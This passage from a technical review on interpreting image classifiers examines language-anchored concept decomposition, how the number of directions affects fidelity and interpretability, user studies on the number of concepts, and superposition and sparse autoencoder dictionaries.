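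Naming the directions therefore reduces fidelity only slightly, but that doesn't show the names are right. For their main evidence on that question, Akash and colleagues removed the language anchor, letting the method learn S as in ordinary NMF, and changed nothing else. On ImageNet, label agreement stayed at 1.000 and insertion fell from 0.973 to 0.942, but deletion fell much further, from 0.902 to 0.507. They conclude that language determines which directions the method finds.

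That much is convincing, but it doesn't show that the directions match their names, because FACE reaches 0.939 and CRAFT 0.808 without using language. The test compares using fixed maps from CLIP with using no fixed maps, so the benefit could come from fixing almost any reasonable maps. A better control would keep the maps but use the wrong vocabulary, such as explaining ambulances with the concepts for cats. If deletion stayed near 0.9, the names would have contributed nothing.

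The insertion scores add to the doubt. If LAD's score follows the same definition as FACE's, its maximum with 25 directions is 0.98, reached when the first direction alone restores every label. The scores of 0.973 and 0.972 then imply that one direction restores the label for at least 80% of the images. Pointy ears alone should not be enough to identify a cat among 1,000 classes, so the leading direction probably represents most of the cat, even though it is named after a part. This is likely because CLIP's similarities span a narrow range. In Colin and colleagues' description task, they ran only from 0.13 to 0.35, and unrelated pairs averaged 0.19. Nearly flat maps push every fitted direction towards the average features of the class. FACE's high scores raise the same suspicion, but its directions have no names that could mislead.

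There is also evidence that the names describe what the directions detect. In the electric guitar pictures, the direction for "maple neck" highlighted the neck every time, whereas unnamed directions had highlighted different parts in different pictures. In a retinal photograph, the direction for "drusen-like structures" highlighted the yellow deposits typical of macular degeneration. CLIP can't explain why the maps highlight the right places, since the scores for a new image come only from the classifier's features. Akash and colleagues also fixed the rule for choosing example images in advance, which reduces the risk of flattering selections.

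The skin lesions are a counterexample. Most concepts were on the edge of the lesion or the skin around it, and none covered the pigmented interior, which dermatologists weigh most heavily. Removing the concepts changed few predictions, and this low deletion score suggests that the classifier was relying on something in the interior that the vocabulary did not include.

On a vision transformer, the named concepts restored the label almost perfectly, with an insertion score of 0.98. However, the region for "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head, and the region for "cold blooded" covered the rocks and water around a crocodile. The deletion score was only 0.02, partly because this network makes its prediction from a separate summary vector that LAD does not change.

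## How the rank affects fidelity and interpretability

The rank sets how many directions someone has to interpret, so researchers look for the smallest rank that still reproduces the classifier's predictions. For a linear head, the number of classes determines a rank at which perfect fidelity is possible.

### How many directions a linear head can use

Suppose a linear head has C classes, and let w_c be the weight vector of class c. Adding the same number to every class score doesn't change the predicted label or any class probability, so the label and probabilities depend only on the differences between scores.

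1. The score of class c minus the score of the last class is (w_c − w_C)ᵀf plus a constant. There are C − 1 of these difference vectors, so they span a subspace of rank C − 1 at most.
2. Project the features onto that subspace. The part that the projection drops, d, is at right angles to every difference vector, so w_cᵀd is the same number for every class.
3. Dropping d therefore shifts all the class scores equally, and the original head gives exactly the same probabilities as before.

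In the toy network, the weights are (1, 1, 0) for "bedroom" and (0, 1, 2) for "kitchen", so the only difference vector is (1, 0, −2). Image 2, with features (5, 0, 2), projects onto this direction as (0.2, 0, −0.4). The head then gives scores of 0.2 for "bedroom" and −0.8 for "kitchen", compared with 5 and 4 for the full features. Both scores are 4.8 lower, so the gap is still 1. This single direction gives the right class for every image, even though the two-dimensional plane of *a* and *b* gave the wrong class for image 2.

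One direction is enough for 2 classes, 15 for 16 classes and 364 for 365 classes. The number of features also limits how many directions are needed, so a head with 1,000 classes and 512 features may need all 512.

Reducing 512 features to eight directions is less drastic than it sounds, because a linear head with 16 classes uses at most 15 dimensions of the feature space.

Matching only the labels can take fewer than C − 1 directions. For example, one direction is enough for three classes if their scores are 0, s − 1 and 2s − 3, where s is the image's coordinate along that direction. The first class has the highest score when s is below 1, the second when s is between 1 and 2, and the third when s is above 2. With two directions, any number of classes can each have the highest score in some region, for example if their weight vectors are evenly spaced around a circle. The number of directions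 needed depends on how the images are arranged in feature space, so researchers have to find it by experiment.

### ELUDE's curves

In *ELUDE*, Ramaswamy and colleagues measured label agreement while increasing the rank of the subspace they added to the labelled attributes. The rank limit in the table, which is the smaller of C − 1 and the number of features, applies to any explanation that computes class scores linearly from the features.

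| Classifier | Limit on useful directions | Attributes alone | With learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor or outdoor | 1 | 95.7% | – |
| 16 scene groups | 15 | 46.2% | over 70% at rank 4, over 75% at rank 8 |
| 365 scenes | 364 | – | over 65% at rank 32, over 70% at rank 64 |
| 200 birds, concept bottleneck | 112 | 29.4% | over 80% at rank 8 |
| 200 birds, ResNet18 | 199 | 26.6% | over 80% at rank 32 |

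Additional directions quickly become less useful. For the sixteen groups, the first four directions add about 24 percentage points and the next four add about 5. For the 365 scenes, going from 32 to 64 directions also adds about 5 points, but that averages less than 0.2 points per direction.

For the bird bottleneck, the paper's introduction gives 16 as the number of dimensions needed to complete the explanation, but the results section and the appendix give 8.

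Ramaswamy and colleagues take the ResNet18's higher rank as a sign that it relies less on the labelled attributes than the bottleneck does. The difference in rank could also come from their feature vectors. The bottleneck's has only 112 numbers, each trained to follow one attribute, while the ResNet18's has 512 without such training. A network with more varied features may need more directions even if it uses the attributes just as much.

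The sixteen-group classifier also may not satisfy the conditions for an exact match at rank 15. Ramaswamy and colleagues describe it as the 365-scene network with its predictions grouped. If the predicted group is the one containing the top-scoring scene, it depends on up to 364 directions. The classifier would then choose "home or hotel" whenever any scene in that group scored highest, a rule that a single weighted sum of the features can't express in general. This may partly explain why even the unrestricted linear fit reached only 78.0%.

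### A rule for choosing the rank

Choosing the rank from a curve requires many fits, so Ramaswamy and colleagues propose a shortcut. They first find r_all, the lowest rank at which the features alone can approximate the classifier. They then subtract r_A, the number of attributes with non-zero weights, and use a power of 2 close to the result. For the sixteen groups, r_all was 32 and r_A was 29, a difference of 3. They still preferred a rank of 8, because agreement within each group levelled off only around there. They suggest that the 29 attributes don't cover all the groups and that the groups left out need extra directions.

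A rank of 32 can't be the minimum. The explanation's weights from features to classes form the product VᵀU, a matrix with only 16 rows, so its rank is at most 16 however many directions U has. Removing the shift shared by all classes lowers the limit to 15. Anyone with a 32-direction solution could therefore compute 15 directions that give identical predictions for every image. If rank 32 fitted better than rank 16, the search is probably the cause, since gradient descent may find a good solution more easily when U and V have spare rows.

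The rule fails when 32 is replaced with the correct bound, because it then gives 15 − 29 = −14. Taken literally, this would mean that the attributes leave nothing to explain, but they reproduce only 46.2% of the predictions. The same calculation gives 1 − 6 = −5 for the indoor/outdoor classifier.

The subtraction assumes that each attribute replaces one dimension of the features. Ramaswamy and colleagues support this by noting that the penalty on the attribute weights encourages the selected attributes to be independent. But independent attributes can still replace the same dimension. Sky and trees both count towards "outdoor", and a two-class head has only one dimension for them to replace. An attribute can also replace only part of a dimension. If a classifier responds to how much of the picture a bed fills, a yes-or-no label for beds captures some of the effect, and the remainder must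 still include a direction to capture the rest.

Rank 8 was chosen after measuring agreement at several ranks, which is more reliable than using the rule to choose the rank. Agreement is also worth plotting separately for each class, because overall agreement can level off while agreement on rare classes is still improving.

### Rank tests with other methods

Bhusal and colleagues tested FACE on a ResNet34 with 5 to 50 directions. On ImageNet and COCO, the insertion and deletion scores rose sharply up to 25 directions and then levelled off. The pattern was similar on the celebrity portraits, but the deletion scores were lower. Importance also became more concentrated in a few directions, as measured by the Gini index, which is 0 when all directions are equally important and approaches 1 when one dominates.

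Some of this improvement comes from the formulas, because the maximum possible scores rise with the number of directions, r. The insertion score can't exceed 1 − 1/(2r), the deletion score r/(r + 1), or the Gini index 1 − 1/r. The maximum deletion score rises from 0.83 at 5 directions to 0.96 at 25, but only to 0.98 at 50. A method whose first direction always carried all the evidence would therefore produce a curve that rises steeply and levels off near 25 directions.

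Akash and colleagues ran a similar test of Language-Anchored Decomposition on 500 ImageNet classes. The table adds the highest possible scores, assuming they used the same definitions as Bhusal and colleagues. The last column, calculated from the deletion score, gives the average number of deletion steps after which the label is still correct.

| Directions per class | Insertion (highest possible) | Deletion (highest possible) | Deletions survived |
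|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.941 (0.950) | 0.860 (0.909) | 0.5 |
| 25 | 0.973 (0.980) | 0.902 (0.962) | 1.5 |
| 50 | 0.985 (0.990) | 0.953 (0.980) | 1.4 |
| 100 | 0.992 (0.995) | 0.956 (0.990) | 3.4 |

Akash and colleagues conclude that faithfulness improves steadily with the number of concepts. But the insertion scores stay within 0.01 of their ceiling throughout, so nearly all of their rise comes from the rise in the ceiling. The deletion scores improve little relative to their ceiling, and the last column gets worse. With 10 concepts, removing the most important one usually changes the label, whereas with 100 the label stays the same after several are removed. The evidence is spread over more directions, so each prediction is harder to explain briefly.

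Label agreement was perfect at every setting, including 10 concepts. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the method gives a low-rank explanation of each class but not of the classifier as a whole. It fits a separate set of directions to each class, so 500 classes at 25 directions each have 12,500 directions in total, far more than the ResNet34's 512 features.

Vielhaben and colleagues measured how many concepts it takes to cover a class's weight vector. Their completeness score, which differs from that of Yeh and colleagues, is the share of the vector's squared length that lies in the subspace spanned by the concepts. For example, the single concept (1, 0, 0) has a completeness of 0.5 for the toy "bedroom" weights (1, 1, 0). The table gives averages for reaching 0.5 on ten ImageNet classes, using a ResNet50 with 2,048 features. The totals are approximate.

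| Method | Concepts needed | Dimensions per concept | Total dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 146.7 | 1 | 147 |
| k-means clustering | 2.7 | 74.7 | 200 |
| MCD | 4.8 | 44.2 | 210 |

The MCD paper emphasises that PCA needs 30 times as many concepts as MCD. However, MCD needs more dimensions in total, so it has moved the complexity inside each concept. The completeness score also doesn't show how few directions are enough, because a class's weight vector is a single direction and has a completeness of 1. The completeness score ignores how much the features vary too, so a subspace that captures half of a weight vector's length could hold almost all of the variation in that class's score, or almost none.

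The rank needed also depends on how the network was trained. For pictures of station wagons, five MCD concepts reached a completeness of 0.89 in one ResNet50 but only 0.49 in another trained with a newer procedure. Across the ten classes, 30 concepts in the newer network had lower completeness than three in the older one. A rank that works for one network may therefore be far too low for another with the same architecture.

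Tests on vision transformers measure fidelity against rank more directly, though for a different task. In *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained a linear head to estimate the distance to each part of an indoor scene. The head sorts distances into 256 ranges, so its rank is at most 256. They took the singular value decomposition of its weights, kept the k strongest directions, projected the features onto them and reused the original head.

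With a network called MAE, 32 directions recovered more than 98% of the head's full accuracy, while DINOv2 needed at least 64. But MAE's full head was much less accurate, placing 60% of points within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance, against 92% for DINOv2. In the example pictures, DINOv2 showed a recognisable room layout with 8 directions, while MAE needed at least 64 to show the outlines of objects. A low rank can therefore mean that a head extracts little detail, which a percentage of the head's own maximum does not show.

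Random subspaces of the same rank did badly, with fewer than 18% of points accurate. This baseline is easy to beat because nobody fitted new weights to the random directions.

Zhou and colleagues also trained the head from three random starts. Up to rank 16, the resulting subspaces were nearly the same, with a similarity above 0.93 for DINOv2. From rank 64 upwards, the subspaces had little in common. If the same holds for classifiers, the directions that add the last few points of fidelity are also the least likely to reappear in a second run, so they are poor candidates for interpretation.

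### Too few directions, or too many

A rank that is too low can spoil the interpretation even if fidelity is perfect. For example, a head with three classes might use three features, which measure the amounts of castle, shop window and golf course in the picture. Castles count towards "cultural", shop windows towards "shopping" and golf courses towards "sports", each with a weight of 1. Two directions, such as (2, −1, −1) and (0, 1, −1), are enough to reproduce every answer, but each of them mixes more than one feature.

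| Picture | Features | Score on (2, −1, −1) | Score on (0, 1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Shop window | (0, 1, 0) | −1 | 1 |
| Golf course | (0, 0, 1) | −1 | −1 |

The lowest-scoring images on the first direction are a mix of shop windows and golf courses. The weights of every direction in this plane add up to zero, so no direction responds only to castles, and rotating the directions within the plane can't separate all three concepts. A third direction wouldn't improve fidelity, but it would give each concept its own direction. The best rank for interpretation can therefore be higher than the lowest rank with perfect fidelity.

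Ramaswamy and colleagues saw signs of this crowding. At ranks 1 and 2, the extreme images for the sixteen-group classifier had no theme they could name. At rank 4, themes of castle-like buildings and people eating appeared. Rank 4 was still too low for the 365-scene classifier. Images at the low end of one direction showed collections of objects, but several other directions seemed to combine multiple concepts. The two bird networks also differed at rank 4. Some of the bottleneck's directions picked out single kinds of bird, while the ordinary ResNet18's directions still looked mixed.

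These are impressions from a few rows of pictures, and the directions within each subspace were arbitrary. A mixed direction at rank 4 could result from an unlucky rotation rather than too few directions. To tell the two apart, someone would have to use the same rule for choosing directions, such as independent component analysis, at every rank.

Extra directions cause different problems. One concept may split into several near-copies, as in Vielhaben and colleagues' PCA results, where one direction covered a broad area of the picture and the others were hardly active. Some directions may also vary from run to run, as those of the depth-estimation heads did. With more than C − 1 directions, some combinations of scores have no effect on the predictions. A 32-direction explanation of sixteen groups has at least 17 independent combinations like this, and describing them would teach a person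 nothing about the classifier.

A higher rank also means more images to inspect. If a reader inspects the nine highest- and nine lowest-scoring images for each direction, that is 144 images for eight directions, 1,152 for 64 and 6,552 for 364.

### How many concepts people can handle

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how the number of concepts affects people's use of an explanation. They recruited 125 participants online and gave each one an explanation with 8, 16 or 32 labelled concepts, or a set of example images without concepts. For each of ten pictures, participants in the concept groups ticked the concepts they could see. The interface used the ticked concepts to calculate a score for each of four scene classes, and the participants chose the class they thought the classifier had predicted.

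| Concepts | Median time per picture | Concepts in the picture that people recognised | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |

With more concepts, people took longer and missed more of what was in the picture. They also spent less time on each concept, down from about 2.2 seconds to 1.4, so they may have checked less carefully. But the predictions didn't get worse. The differences between the three groups are tiny compared with the spread among participants.

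The test used only pictures for which the explanation, given the correct labels, picks the classifier's class, so someone who recognised every concept would have scored 100%. Participants lost about 35 points through mistakes in using the explanation, which no measure of fidelity would detect.

In a second task, participants saw how accurately explanations of different lengths matched the classifier and chose the length they preferred. Of these participants, 28% chose 8 concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and only 6% chose 64. The remaining 12% or so chose 4, the shortest option. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts.

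The evidence for that number is mostly what participants preferred. Nobody used an explanation with 64 concepts, and prediction accuracy was flat over the range that people used. Preferences may also depend on the audience. The participants had little background in machine learning, and Ramaswamy and colleagues note that developers looking for faults might accept a longer explanation if it were more accurate.

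The limit may not apply directly to learned directions. The participants worked with named objects, whereas someone studying a subspace has to name the directions first, which should make each one harder to use than a labelled concept. But a researcher only has to name each direction once, and a computer can calculate the scores for new images. Thirty-two directions may be too many for a person to consider for every image but manageable for a team that spends a week studying one classifier.

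### Does interpretability peak at a middle rank?

Interpretability should peak at an intermediate rank if the main problem is mixed directions at low ranks and the reader's workload at high ranks. None of these studies measured such a peak.

Ramaswamy and colleagues increased the rank, but only they judged the images. In their study with participants, they varied the number of concepts, but the concepts came with reliable names, so the study could detect only the disadvantages of adding more. Bhusal and colleagues tested ten ranks without asking anyone to interpret the directions. Akash and colleagues state that a larger vocabulary makes individual images harder to interpret, but they don't report measuring this. Vielhaben and colleagues come closest to describing a middle ground. After looking at concepts for basketballs, golden retrievers and airliners, they prefer MCD's "medium broad"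 concepts to the very broad ones from k-means and the mostly narrow ones from PCA. Those methods also differ in how they find concepts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of dimensions.

A direct test of how rank affects interpretability would vary only the rank and keep the classifier, the probe images and the rule for choosing directions fixed. People would predict each direction's score for ordinary images, then predict the classifier's label from all the directions. The two results could easily differ, for example if predictions of the scores kept improving up to rank 64 but predictions of the label stopped improving at rank 8.

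An easier measurement would combine fidelity with how reliably people can name the directions. Suppose an explanation with eight directions reproduces 75% of the classifier's predictions, but people can reliably name only three of the directions. Setting the other five scores to their averages and recomputing the agreement would give the share of predictions that the three named directions reproduce. Ramaswamy and colleagues don't report this share for the directions they named. Plotting it against rank would show whether extra directions help people understand more of the classifier or only make the explanation match more of its predictions.

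### More concepts than dimensions

More fundamentally, counting dimensions may be the wrong way to count concepts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) defines superposition as a network representing more features than it has dimensions, where "features" means separate properties of the input, not the individual numbers in f. A 512-dimensional space has at most 512 directions at right angles to each other, so if the network represents more properties than that, some of their directions must overlap. Superposition can still work if few properties are present at once, because a nonlinear step can then remove the small, unwanted signals that the overlap causes.

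In the castle example, the two-dimensional plane contains three evenly spaced directions, (1, −0.5, −0.5), (−0.5, 1, −0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5, 1), one for each concept. A castle scores 1 on its own direction and −0.5 on the other two, so setting negative scores to zero leaves only "castle". A picture with a castle and a shop window scores 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the same step leaves the right two concepts at half their strength. So three concepts fit into two dimensions, but a list of two directions can't give each one its own entry.

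If networks do this on a large scale, a handful of directions will always be mixtures. The alternative is a sparse dictionary, a list of perhaps thousands of directions of which only a few are active for any one input. Researchers usually learn it with a sparse autoencoder. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes a theoretical argument for this approach by Klindt and colleagues. They argue that a trained classifier's features contain the underlying properties of the images, mixed by an invertible linear map, and that sparse coding can undo the mixing.

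*Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests sparse autoencoder dictionaries on a convolutional network that sorts microscope pictures of neurons into four classes: healthy cells and three Parkinson's mutations. The autoencoders were trained on a layer with 512 features. The table gives results for one strength of the sparsity penalty. "Accuracy" is that of a linear classifier using the dictionary's scores. With the original features, accuracy was 90.3%.

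| Dictionary size | Directions in use | Active at each position | Variance lost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1,021 | 2.7 | 73% | 88.5% |
| 2,048 | 2,035 | 4.2 | 53% | 89.6% |
| 4,096 | 3,970 | 7.6 | 40% | 89.5–89.9% |
| 8,192 | 3,733 | 9.8 | 30% | 89.9% |

The dictionary directions also seemed to separate concepts better than the network's own feature maps. Some feature maps responded to both mitochondria and lysosomes (two kinds of structure inside cells), while the dictionary separated them. Park and colleagues conclude that the layer represented many concepts in overlapping dimensions.

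Mixed feature maps alone are weak evidence that a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) points out that a neuron can respond to several properties simply because the network's directions are rotated relative to its neurons. For example, if two neurons represent mitochondria with the direction (0.6, 0.8) and lysosomes with (0.8, −0.6), both neurons respond to both structures, even though there are only as many concepts as dimensions. A low-rank method could separate the two concepts perfectly.

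The number of directions in use isn't a count of the network's concepts either, because the researcher chooses the dictionary's size, and a larger dictionary can divide one concept among several entries. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists duplicate entries among the known failures of sparse autoencoders, along with dead entries, which almost never activate and can make up 10–50% of a poorly tuned dictionary. More than half of the entries in the table's largest dictionary were unused. The levelling-off near 4,000 might reflect the number of patterns in the pictures, or training might just have failed to use the extra entries.

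The accuracy column supports low-rank explanations of the classifier's answers. A four-class linear head can use only three directions to tell the classes apart. The smallest dictionary lost 73% of the variance but less than two percentage points of accuracy, so most of what the layer represents has little to do with separating the four classes. Park and colleagues also chose this layer because the effective rank of the network's final layer had dropped sharply, which they called a "collapse". The earlier layer predicted how many cells were dying better than the final layer did, although the network wasn't trained to report this. This fits a 2020 finding, cited by Zhou and colleagues, that the last-layer features of training images from the same class move closer together as training continues. If each class's features converged to a single point, the differences between the C points would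 span at most C − 1 dimensions.

The objection is therefore strongest for earlier layers and for questions about everything a network represents. It is much weaker for a linear head, which has no nonlinear step to filter out interference between overlapping concepts. The features can affect the probabilities only through C − 1 numbers, however many concepts they contain. A low-rank subspace can keep all of them, though it may still be hard to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* likewise describes superposition in general as holding in some settings and failing in others.

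In a low-rank explanation, every direction may matter for every image. The 4,096-entry dictionary has only about eight active entries at each position, which a person could check, but someone first has to interpret nearly 4,000 directions. That is only practical if a computer proposes names for most of them, and each name then needs its own test.

A low-rank subspace can be combined with a sparse dictionary by first projecting the features onto the subspace the head uses and then learning the dictionary inside it. The three castle, shop-window and golf-course directions are a dictionary of this kind, with more entries than the rank. They work as long as pictures rarely contain all three things. When a picture contains equal amounts of all three, the score along each direction is zero, but the head also gives the three classes equal scores, so the explanation loses nothing that affects the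 prediction.
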